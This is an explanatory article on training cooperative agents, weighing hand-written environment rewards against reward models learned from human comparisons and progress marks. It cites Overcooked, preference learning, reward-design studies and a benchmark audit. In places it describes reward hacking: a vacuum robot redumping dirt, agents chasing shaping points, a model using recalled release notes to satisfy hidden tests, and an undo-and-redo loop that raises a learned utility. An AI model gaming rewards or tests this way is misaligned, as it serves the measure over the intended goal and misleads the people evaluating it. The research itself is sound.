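# Learned reward models versus environment rewards for training cooperative agents

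## Rewards, reward models and cooperative agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score, called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more reward next time. Cooperative agents pursue a shared goal, either as a team or as assistants to a person, and their reward can come from two sources. A programmer can write a rule that computes an environment reward from events in the environment, such as one point per delivered dish. Alternatively, researchers can collect judgements about which behaviour is better and fit a reward model to them, then train the agents on the model's predictions, called learned rewards. Learned rewards appeal most where nobody knows how to write the rule. Researchers disagree about whether they can also replace existing rules, and about how the agents' behaviour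 would change.

### Two cooks and a pot of soup

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a small test environment based on the video game Overcooked. It has since become one of the standard environments for studying cooperation. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. At every timestep, each cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact", which has an effect that depends on the tile in front of the cook. Each soup served gives both cooks a reward of 20, regardless of who did the work. Evaluation episodes last 400 timesteps.

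A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Here it is a neural network that takes the state of the kitchen and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, so a pair that serves ten soups has a return of 200. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor slightly below one per step. With a factor of 0.99, a soup served at step 100 counts for about 7.3 instead of 20, so serving sooner gives a higher discounted return. Training starts from a policy that acts roughly at random, and the algorithm then makes actions that led to higher returns more probable.

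Both cooks receive the same 20 points as a team reward, even if one fetched every onion and the other stood in a corner. The training algorithm must therefore work out how much each cook contributed, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

### What each agent observes

In the original kitchen both cooks observe everything, but members of most real teams do not. The standard mathematical model of cooperation, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), takes this into account. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) introduced the name with the example of two robots that push a box together when constant communication is impractical.

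Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the current definition. There are n agents and a set of states. At each step, every agent i picks an action a_i, and these make up the joint action **a**. A transition function T(s, **a**, s′) gives the probability of moving from state s to s′ under **a**, and a reward function R(s, **a**) gives the whole team one number. Each agent then receives its own observation o_i, whose probability depends on the joint action and the new state. The process stops after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or continues with discounting.

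No agent observes the full state, so each does better with a memory. A local policy therefore maps an agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The joint policy is the set of all local policies, and a solution is a joint policy with the highest expected return. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the kitchen to fit this model better. It limits how far each cook can see and hides information such as the recipe, so one cook may have to infer the order from the other's actions.

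The problem is much harder when each agent sees only part of the environment. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can face 7 different observation histories, which allows 2⁷ = 128 deterministic local policies and 16,384 joint ones. Over five steps, there are 31 histories, about 2.1 billion local policies and some 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems exactly in general, even for two agents. Practical methods don't enumerate every policy, but the count also matters for learned rewards, because a reward model learns only from examples, and any feasible set of examples covers a tiny fraction of what a team might do.

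The other cooperative setting is an agent that helps a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled it as a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets the game in a kitchen, where the robot does not know which recipe the person has in mind and both receive a reward of 1 if they make it. The robot therefore lacks information about the goal, whereas an agent in an ordinary Dec-POMDP typically lacks information about the state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot's case is easier because the person's goal is the only private information, which allows the game to be reduced to a single-agent problem with a hidden state.

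### The intended goal and its two approximations

The intended goal is what designers or users want from the agents. In the kitchen, this might be a helper that gets soup out quickly, keeps out of the way and copes when its partner does things in an unusual order. The environment reward of 20 per soup counts only soups, and it is also a design choice. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) gives both agents 1.0 per delivered dish in the same kitchen layouts, which rescales every return without changing the best policy. *NestRL* (2026) changes the reward more, giving all agents 0.5 points when one of them handles an object for the first time and 1.0 whenever a recipe advances. These extra rewards help an untrained agent that would almost never finish a dish by luck, but handling objects is not a goal in itself.

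A written reward can miss the intended goal badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in this way while serving the intended goal worse.

A learned reward instead approximates the same goal from human evidence. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a person conveys their intention for the task through examples of play and through comparisons, and the agent receives only a number inferred from these. Part of the intention can be lost when the person judges, and again when the model generalises from the judgements to behaviour that nobody judged. "Reward prediction" in this sense differs from both the prediction error of neuroscience, the difference between received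 and predicted reward that *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* discusses, and the auxiliary training task of *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), in which a network predicts the environment's next reward from three recent frames.

Researchers rarely have the intended goal as a number they can measure against, so many choose a written reward and treat it as the truth. They use this oracle reward to generate the judgements, score the trained agents, or both. Such experiments can test how well a learned reward recovers the oracle reward, but not whether either one matches what people want.

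### How a reward model is trained and used

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought reward learning from comparisons into deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. Earlier researchers had followed the same basic approach on small problems, with features of the behaviour that they coded by hand. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, break the procedure into four phases, which repeat:

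1. The current policy, random at first, acts in the environment, and the system stores segments of its behaviour without any reward attached.
2. A person or an automated judge compares pairs of segments. Each answer is a preference label, a record that the judge rated one behaviour above another.
3. A supervised learning algorithm fits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to increase the predicted reward. The improved policy then supplies new behaviour for the first phase.

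In Christiano and colleagues' system, these processes run at the same time. The segments are video clips one to two seconds long, and hired raters spent an average of three to five seconds comparing each pair. They could also rate the two clips as equal or decline to compare them.

A label records which clip won and not by how much, so the method needs a bridge from wins to numbers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let R_A and R_B be the total predicted rewards of clips A and B. Then

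P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

If clip A has a total reward of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability that the judge prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5, and a lead of 3 for A gives 0.95. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose A. If the judge chose B, it is 1.31, and fitting pushes B's reward up and A's down.

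The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the model's output to have a mean of zero. The formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is large. But human raters make mistakes however large the gap is, so the 2017 system assumes that one answer in ten is random. This assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predicted probabilities at 0.95.

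The tests in that paper covered agents working alone. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true written reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the learned reward did better than the written one, apparently because raters favoured any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Each result with human raters rests on a single run, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The most telling demonstration was on a task with no written reward, where a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

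Repeating the cycle matters because the policy keeps reaching situations that earlier labels did not include. Researchers use the term "coverage" for how well the labelled behaviours include those that the agents may later show. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

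In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the procedure to teams of language-model agents because, they argue, hand-written metrics for such work are often incomplete and hard to combine. They keep the Dec-POMDP but withhold the reward function from the agents. An annotator with access to an oracle reward compares two episodes of joint behaviour, and the agents learn only from these comparisons. The reward model takes in the joint history of all the agents, predicts a reward for each turn, and adds these up to give the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each label therefore applies to the whole team's behaviour over an episode and does not directly show which agent or turn made the difference. Liu and colleagues also point out that good coverage is harder to reach than with one agent because there are more possible joint behaviours.

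### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Reward functions can be learned from demonstrations as well as from comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with examples of someone doing a task and infers a reward function that would explain them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), set out the problem and its main difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Less trivially, a cook who carries onions to a pot may be trying to serve soup or only to fill the pot. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed, and more data of the same kind does not resolve it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that infinitely many rewards remain feasible however many demonstrations there are. Proposed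 remedies include demonstrations in several environments or by several experts, and additional human feedback.

The usual methods also assume that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible, without considering what an observer will learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to show why this is a poor way to teach. A person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two staples. A robot that began with no knowledge of the person's preferences infers that staples matter much more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. Had the person made one of each, the robot would have inferred an even preference and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose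 0.02 on the demonstration but gain 4.1 from what the robot makes. In a cooperative setting, people therefore have good reason to behave in ways that lead the usual methods to infer the wrong preferences.

### Changing only the source of the reward

The behaviour of cooperative agents depends on much more than reward. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in the original kitchen, each with copies of itself, and then paired them with one another. In the Counter Circuit layout, these pairs had a mean score of 59. When training episodes began from a wider range of situations, the mean was 140 on the same delivery task. Carroll and colleagues also kept the task reward the same, but changed the training partner. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together and much worse with a model of human play. Agents trained with such a model did better with it and, by a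 smaller margin, with real people.

If a study introduces a reward model and also changes the training partners or starting situations, researchers cannot attribute the outcome to the reward. The informative comparison replaces the environment reward with a learned one, keeps the agents, tasks and training algorithm the same, and measures how the agents' behaviour changes.

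## The case for rewards written into the environment

Most of the arguments for a written reward follow from the fact that it is a short program. The delivery rule in the kitchen depends only on whether a soup has reached the serving counter, so it returns a number for every state the two cooks can reach, including states its programmer never thought of. That number may be a poor guide to what people want in an unforeseen situation, but unlike a reward model's prediction, it doesn't depend on whether anyone labelled a similar situation.

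Computing a reward from a written rule also takes almost no compute. In *GARDEN*, a study of kitchen and combat teams, Urgun (2026) trained each team for about five million steps. A rater who spent four seconds on every step would need 231 days of nonstop work to judge one such run. Nobody attempts this. Reward models instead generalize from a few hundred or a few thousand labels, so most of their outputs are estimates, whereas a written rule defines the reward at every step.

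A written reward also stays the same throughout training. Liu and colleagues warn that rewards estimated from limited or noisy labels can be inaccurate, and that training becomes unstable if the reward changes along with the policies. Researchers can prevent this by freezing the reward model, but then it receives no labels for new behaviour the agents develop. Reviewers can also inspect a written reward. If it gives too many points for picking up dishes, they can find the line and change the figure, whereas the same fault in a reward model lies somewhere in the weights of a neural network.

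### Outcomes that a program can check

The training of language models has given this case practical support. In 2025 and 2026, developers widely used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests or doing a calculation with a known answer. The program's score for each answer serves directly as the reward, without a reward model.

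Liu and colleagues train teams of language-model agents on such rewards as a comparison for their learned ones. In one task, two small models write a Python program together without communicating: one writes a helper function, and the other writes a main function that should call it. The checker gives 0.5 for valid code, 0.4 for a valid signature on the helper, 0.6 for a valid signature on the main function, and 1 if the combined file has no syntax errors. It then runs the file against unit tests for up to five seconds and adds a reward in proportion to the share of tests that pass. It adds a bonus of 1.5 if the main function makes real use of the helper. Training on this reward with the best of three algorithms raised the pass rate from 50.0% to 75.2%, although the evaluation set held only 16 problems.

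Unit tests are a fairly strong check because they run the code. For other goals, the programmer has to rely on weaker proxies. In another of the tasks, two agents summarise a Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. The written reward depends on how much longer the second summary is, how many more distinct words it uses, how much vocabulary the two share, and how often transition words occur, which is a proxy for logical coherence. No term compares either summary with the post, so two well-proportioned summaries of the wrong post could earn the maximum reward.

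The main objection to written rewards is that they, like learned reward models, are proxies for the intended goal, and they can include only what the programmer found a way to count.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The delivery reward in the kitchen is sparse because the cooks receive nothing until a soup reaches the counter. Sparse rewards tend to match the goal closely. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, not how. But agents find it hard to learn from sparse rewards, since untrained cooks almost never complete a delivery by luck.

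Designers therefore make the reward dense by adding smaller rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In the version of the kitchen that Urgun used, the default shaping gives a cook 3 points for placing an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when the kitchen needs one and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Such rewards favour a particular way of doing the task, and agents may pursue them and neglect the task itself.

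Shaping can avoid this if it takes a particular form. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor and the potential Φ is a number the designer assigns to each state. Suppose Φ is 3 while a cook holds a dish and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up a dish gives a reward of 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97. Putting it down one step later gives 0 − 3 = −3, or −2.97 after discounting. The cook gains nothing by repeating the cycle, whereas a flat 3 points for every pickup would reward the cook for repeating it.

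Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, note that potential-based shaping has a similar guarantee for several agents. It preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. They add that someone still has to design a useful potential, which is laborious in a busy multi-agent environment. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that agents will find it within the available training time.

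### How experts design rewards

In practice, most designers adjust the reward values until the agent behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 people designing a reward for a single agent. All 30 had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students.

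The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a training algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and those whose agents ranked in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

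Participants could have used a correct sparse reward that gave 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and found that 53% of the rewards failed to encode the task. Most of these failed only when food and water were in opposite corners, and 83% of all the rewards worked when the two were close.

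One participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, because the small rewards there add up, while a trip to the food risks the penalties for thirst. Most participants (83%) likewise ranked the states from worst to best, as if the agent would be graded on each one separately. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

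A reward chosen by trial and error can also work well only with the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards for this task under different settings of one simple learning algorithm, scoring agents by the number of steps they spent without hunger. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). A designer who picks the best reward under one setting therefore learns very little about how it will do under another.

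The human study supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangement, 15 had discarded a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, but the criterion is lenient, because a participant with several discarded rewards and three algorithms had many chances to meet it.

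A defender of written rewards can accept all this but argue that it counts more against improvised shaping than against writing rewards down. When Booth and colleagues tested 107 of the participants' rewards with four algorithms, the plain sparse reward did best with two of the four. Their task is also very small and has only one agent.

### Closing loopholes in a team reward

Teams give a reward designer more to worry about, because agents can reach the right result while dividing the work badly. In a tool-use task from Liu and colleagues, two agents respond to a user's request by calling external functions. They work in parallel to save time, so the user benefits only if they make different calls. The written reward has six parts:

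| What the program checks | Largest effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| At least one readable call | +0.1 |
| Correct function names and arguments | +1.5 |
| Expected number of calls, evenly shared | +0.4 |
| Duplicated calls | −0.6 |
| An inactive agent | −0.3 |
| Excess calls | −0.1 |

Liu and colleagues added the three penalties to avoid reward hacking. On a request that needs four calls, the team earns the maximum of 2 if each agent makes two correct and different calls. If one agent makes all four while the other does nothing, the team keeps 1.6 for correct calls but loses 0.3 for the inactive agent and some of the 0.4 for coordination. Its total is then between 1.3 and 1.7, which is still far better than for a wrong answer.

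Anyone can see these priorities in the table and dispute them. The penalty for a duplicated call is up to six times the penalty for an excess call, which makes more sense when a repeated call might send a payment twice than when it only looks up the weather again. The reward for an even split is a proxy for speed, and it favours the wrong division of labour when one call is slow and three are quick. The penalties also cover only the loopholes that the designers foresaw.

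### Tests that reject correct work

A written check can also mark good work as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. The set is a benchmark rather than a training reward, but it scores code much as a verifiable reward would, by running tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI had already tried to remove faulty problems when it created the set in 2024, by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates.

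For the audit, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. This rate does not apply to the whole set, because the sample consisted of problems that models tend to fail, but the roughly 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16% of the set is faulty.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details of one particular solution. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for more than the description specified. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests cover three.

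If a developer used such tests as a training reward, many correct solutions would receive no reward, and agents would be rewarded for guessing what the tests require. This is an inference, since the audit did not involve training with these tests as rewards. But the audit found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning used release notes it had apparently seen in training to identify a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

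OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. The engineers could find these faults because they could read the tests, which supports the claim that written checks can be audited. But the faults had survived an earlier expert review, and OpenAI needed several large rounds of human labelling to find them.

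### Language models that write reward code

Supporters of written rewards reply that designers should treat such faults as bugs and write better rewards. Expert time has been the obstacle, but language models now do part of the work. In Eureka, a 2024 system for agents that work alone, a language model writes a reward function and revises the code using statistics from a training run. The result is still an ordinary program that people can read and that does not change during a training run.

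Urgun and Gungor adapted the idea to pairs of cooks. A language model receives a description of the task and the available measurements, and writes four shaping programs. A filter rejects programs that give inconsistent results or cannot handle missing data, and limits the size of the rewards. The researchers then train new cooks on each program. The cooks receive the shaping rewards in addition to the 20 points per soup, but the comparison between programs counts only soups. The language model receives these scores, together with measures of how evenly the shaping reaches the two cooks and how closely their actions depend on each other. It then writes four more programs.

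The table gives the average return over 200 steps for the best program after two rounds, compared with cooks trained on the sparse reward alone:

| Kitchen | Sparse reward alone | With generated shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 381 |

The proportional gains are largest in the two kitchens where cooks trained on the sparse reward barely learned the task. Urgun and Gungor report that those cooks made only 0.15 valid deliveries per episode in Coordination Ring. That would give a return of 3, not the reported 13, so one of the two figures is probably wrong, though the improvement is large either way. Because the baseline had no reward shaping, the comparison confirms that dense rewards help but doesn't show whether the language model designs them better than a human would. The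 reported spread is across evaluation episodes, not training runs, so another training run might give noticeably different results.

Urgun's GARDEN sets a harder test. It compares generated rewards with the default shaping and applies them to scenarios that the language model did not see while writing. The method works as follows:

1. Urgun trains teams with the default reward on three development scenarios and records what they do.
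2. A language-model agent studies the source code and the recordings, writes its own analysis programs, and may test drafts in up to two full training runs before it submits a reward program.
3. It produces six programs in this way, two in each of three rounds, and each new round can draw on the results of earlier ones.
4. A fixed rule selects the program with the largest average improvement in task score over the default reward.
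5. Urgun freezes that program and trains new teams with it, from scratch, on two scenarios withheld from the language model.

Two examples from the development phase show what the analysis can find. In one kitchen, the agent found that the cooks had left the second pot empty through eight recorded episodes. Its next reward program accounted for demand and shared some of the credit for production between the cooks. They began to use both pots, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve per episode. In a combat scenario, a team trained on a first draft that penalized the loss of individual units won 22 of 256 battles. The agent found that units were missing chances to fire, removed the individual penalties and revised several other terms. A team trained on the new version won 238. Because several parts of each reward changed at once, it is unclear which changes produced the improvements.

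On the withheld kitchens, returns rose by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and 52.5% in Counter Circuit, averaged over ten training runs. In two combat scenarios, the mean win rate rose from 51.0% to 89.9%. Most of this gain came from a battle of ten units against eleven, where the win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1%. In a battle between equal numbers with random unit types, it rose from 74.6% to 83.6%.

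Urgun also tried two simpler methods on the combat scenarios. One gave a language model only standard training statistics and reached a mean of 84.2%. The other followed the Eureka procedure and reached 79.2%. In the equal battle, the Eureka-style reward reached 70.8%, which was worse than the default. GARDEN made 155 calls to the language model, while the simpler methods made 18 each, so its lead may come from the extra computation as well as the better evidence.

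The kitchen gains might have been smaller against a baseline trained with the software's usual configuration. Urgun kept the default shaping at full strength throughout training, whereas the usual configuration reduces it over time, so cooks can rely on the extra points early on and concentrate on soups later. Urgun also ran only one search per method, and another search might have produced a better or worse program.

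Both methods need an existing task score, because they choose between programs by counting soups or victories. They can find a better way to teach a written goal, but they cannot show that the goal is wrong. For example, they would select a program that trains a helper to deliver more soup by crowding its partner out of the kitchen.

### Default rewards as the standard of truth

These gains matter for experiments that use an environment's default reward as the oracle reward, but their implications depend on which part of the default reward the experiment uses. Urgun replaced the shaping and kept the 20 points per soup as the measure of success, so the results don't cast doubt on using those points to measure deliveries. But they show that agents trained on the default reward can fall well short of what the same algorithm can achieve. In Forced Coordination, agents trained on the default reward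 earned only 63% of the return that agents trained on the generated reward did. If a learned reward matches the default in such a kitchen, it has matched a baseline with a lot of room for improvement. If it beats the default, it may simply provide better shaping, which is not evidence that it comes closer to what people want.

The problem is worse when the oracle that generates the preference labels includes the shaping rewards. Suppose that in one short clip from a kitchen with two pots, a cook serves a soup and the team earns 20 points. In another, the cooks place six onions and pick up a dish, earning 3 shaping points for each action and 21 in total, but serve nothing. An oracle that includes shaping ranks the second clip higher, while an oracle that counts only deliveries ranks the first higher. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the labels with shaping would therefore also rank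 the clip with no delivery higher.

Booth and colleagues found that a reward that does well with one algorithm may do badly with another. A fair comparison would therefore test the learned reward and a carefully shaped written one under more than one training algorithm, and judge both only by how well the agents perform the task.

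## The case for rewards learned from human judgement

Supporters of learned rewards argue that people can recognise much of what makes a good partner, even where nobody can write it down as a program. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of asking someone to set down a cup nearby. A written reward for this request would have to handle many phrasings and many ways of complying, ignore the colour of the cup and define "near". A person watching can usually tell at once whether the helper has done it. In the kitchen, a programmer can penalise collisions between the cooks, but whether one cook is in the way depends on what the other was about to do.

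The argument assumes that people judge such behaviour fairly consistently, and that a model can extend their judgements to behaviour nobody rated.

### Marking progress in a simulated house

Abramson and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea in Playhouse, a simulated three-dimensional house. One player, the setter, makes requests or asks questions. The other, the solver, responds by moving around, handling objects and writing replies. Setters chose their own requests or followed a loose prompt, such as asking the other player to hand them something. Episodes lasted five minutes.

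The researchers first trained an agent to imitate human solvers, which is called behavioural cloning. People then played as setters with this agent. In some episodes, a second person watched, took control of the agent when it was failing, finished the task and handed control back.

Raters later watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked the moments when it made progress or regressed. If the request was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each counted as progress. Picking up a different object or knocking things over counted as regress. Under the raters' instructions, asking a relevant question also counted as progress, such as asking which of two balls to use after the setter mentioned a ball.

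The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes total about 30,000 hours of recordings. Open-ended requests required far more human judgements than a backflip, which Christiano and colleagues taught with only 900 comparisons. Most episodes had a single rater, so the labels mostly reflect individual opinions.

### Comparing two moments of one episode

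In the usual method, a judge picks the better of two clips. This is hard when the clips show different rooms, objects and requests. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared earlier and later moments of the same episode, and called their method the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model.

A neural network takes all the images and dialogue the solver has observed up to time t and outputs a utility, U(x_t), which estimates how well the episode is going. If a rater marked progress between times t₁ and t₂, the method treats this as a preference for the later moment. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula, using the two utilities in place of the total rewards of two clips.

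If there are only progress marks between two moments, training raises the later moment's estimated utility relative to the earlier one's, and if there are only regress marks, training lowers it. The method skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. If there are no marks between them, it penalises any change in utility, so the estimate should stay level while nothing important happens.

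For about a third of the episodes, the researchers also created an extra example of failure by swapping in a request from another episode or replacing the solver's words with an unrelated remark. Carrying a duck to the bedroom, for example, becomes the wrong response when the new request is about something else. These examples make the model less likely to reward busy-looking behaviour regardless of the request.

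### From utilities to rewards

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t).

Suppose the utility is 0.2 when the person asks for the duck, 0.5 once the agent holds it, 0.4 after a wrong turn and 0.9 when the duck is on the shelf. The rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. They sum to 0.7, which is the final utility minus the initial one, because the utilities in between cancel out.

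If U depended only on the request and the current state of the house, this would guard against repeated work much as potential-based shaping does. Taking the duck off the shelf might lower the utility from 0.9 to 0.5, and putting the duck back would return the utility to exactly 0.9. The agent would receive a reward of −0.4 and, one step later, a reward of 0.4, which the researchers' discount factor of 0.96 reduces to 0.384. It would therefore lose 0.016 by undoing and redoing its work.

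But the real U depends on the whole history. After the duck goes back on the shelf, the house looks the same as before, but the history now contains a removal and a second placement. If the model gives this longer history a utility of 0.95, the second reward is 0.45, or 0.432 after discounting, and the agent gains 0.032 from the cycle. It could repeat the cycle for as long as the utility kept rising. The raters' marks don't rule this out, because they record only the direction of a change, not its size. The model still needs the history, though, because it shows what the person asked and whether the agent has already answered.

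In the experiments, the trained agents completed tasks sooner than the imitation agents did, which is some evidence that the trained agents had not learned to repeat work for reward.

The marks have another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. Raters find it easier to judge a moment by its immediate effect, and the method gives every mark equal importance. If an agent has to take a step back to reach a longer-term goal, raters may mark that step as regress, and the agent may learn to avoid it. In a kitchen, a cook might learn not to step away from the pot to let a partner through.

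### Results with people

Abramson and colleagues trained their agent on replays of earlier episodes. The system recreated the starting position and repeated what the human setter had said and done, while the agent acted freely. Because the replayed setter could not react, the agent got no answer if it asked which ball to use, even though a rater would have marked the question as progress. The agent therefore had little chance to learn back-and-forth interaction, a serious gap in training a partner.

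The researchers also tried replacing the replays with a second agent that imitated human setters. Agents trained this way did equally well in live tests with people but worse on a set of deliberately difficult requests.

In the main live test, people gave an agent an average of 3.5 instructions over five minutes and judged whether it had succeeded. The agent trained with the learned reward succeeded 89% of the time. This is 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures), which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time. An agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse.

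The final agent kept learning by imitation alongside the learned reward, so the result shows that the reward can improve an already competent agent, not that it could train one from scratch. McKinney and colleagues later found that learned rewards can fail when a new agent trains on them from scratch.

Another result depends less on human opinion. In a scripted test, a program told the agent to put one object next to another and checked whether it had. The agent was never trained on the result of this check, but training on the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate. It also did better than imitation agents with more than twice as many parameters, so the learned reward helped more than a larger network would have.

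The researchers caution that their reward model gives useful judgements only near the behaviour of the current policy, because people rate what agents have already done. They therefore tried repeating the whole cycle for one kind of request, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, fitted a reward model and trained a new agent, then collected 66,000 episodes with that agent and repeated the process. The second agent outscored human players on a test of tower building. This is an encouraging sign that repeating the cycle can widen the range of behaviour the reward model judges well, but it took 121,000 episodes for a single kind of task.

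### Six scripted tasks and 162 requests

The study also includes a direct comparison with written rewards. The researchers trained agents on six scripted tasks: going somewhere, lifting an object, positioning an object, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. A program generated each request and detected success. Agents trained on these written rewards did well on the same six tasks.

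The researchers then tested the agents on 162 scenarios from episodes where people had tried to challenge an agent, for example by asking for a tower of tissue rolls. Every agent attempted each scenario ten times, and people judged the attempts. The agents trained on scripted rewards did poorly, while those trained on the learned reward did significantly better than imitation agents. Abramson and colleagues conclude that scripted rewards have limits when the goal is natural interaction with people.

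We can't tell from this comparison whether the source of the reward made the difference. The agents with scripted rewards practised six kinds of request in machine-generated phrases, whereas the others practised a huge variety of requests in people's own words. Such narrow training would probably have hurt performance on the 162 scenarios under any kind of reward. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train an agent with the learned reward on the six tasks alone, or script rewards for a much wider range of tasks.

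A supporter of learned rewards can fairly reply that the learned reward made the broad training possible, because nobody had to write a separate check for every request in the recordings. The experiment therefore supports the practical claim that learned rewards can extend training to requests that have no script, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that human judgement teaches the same task better than a script does.

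Later work shows that an agent trained more broadly can learn from written checks and still do well by human standards. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that acts in Playhouse, other research environments and commercial video games. People explored these worlds and suggested tasks, and the researchers paired each task with a program that verifies success. After training on these checks, the agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human performance, including on tasks that people judged. But the agent also started from a version of Gemini, Google's large language model, and first learned from a large collection of human play. These advantages could have contributed more to its success than the checks did.

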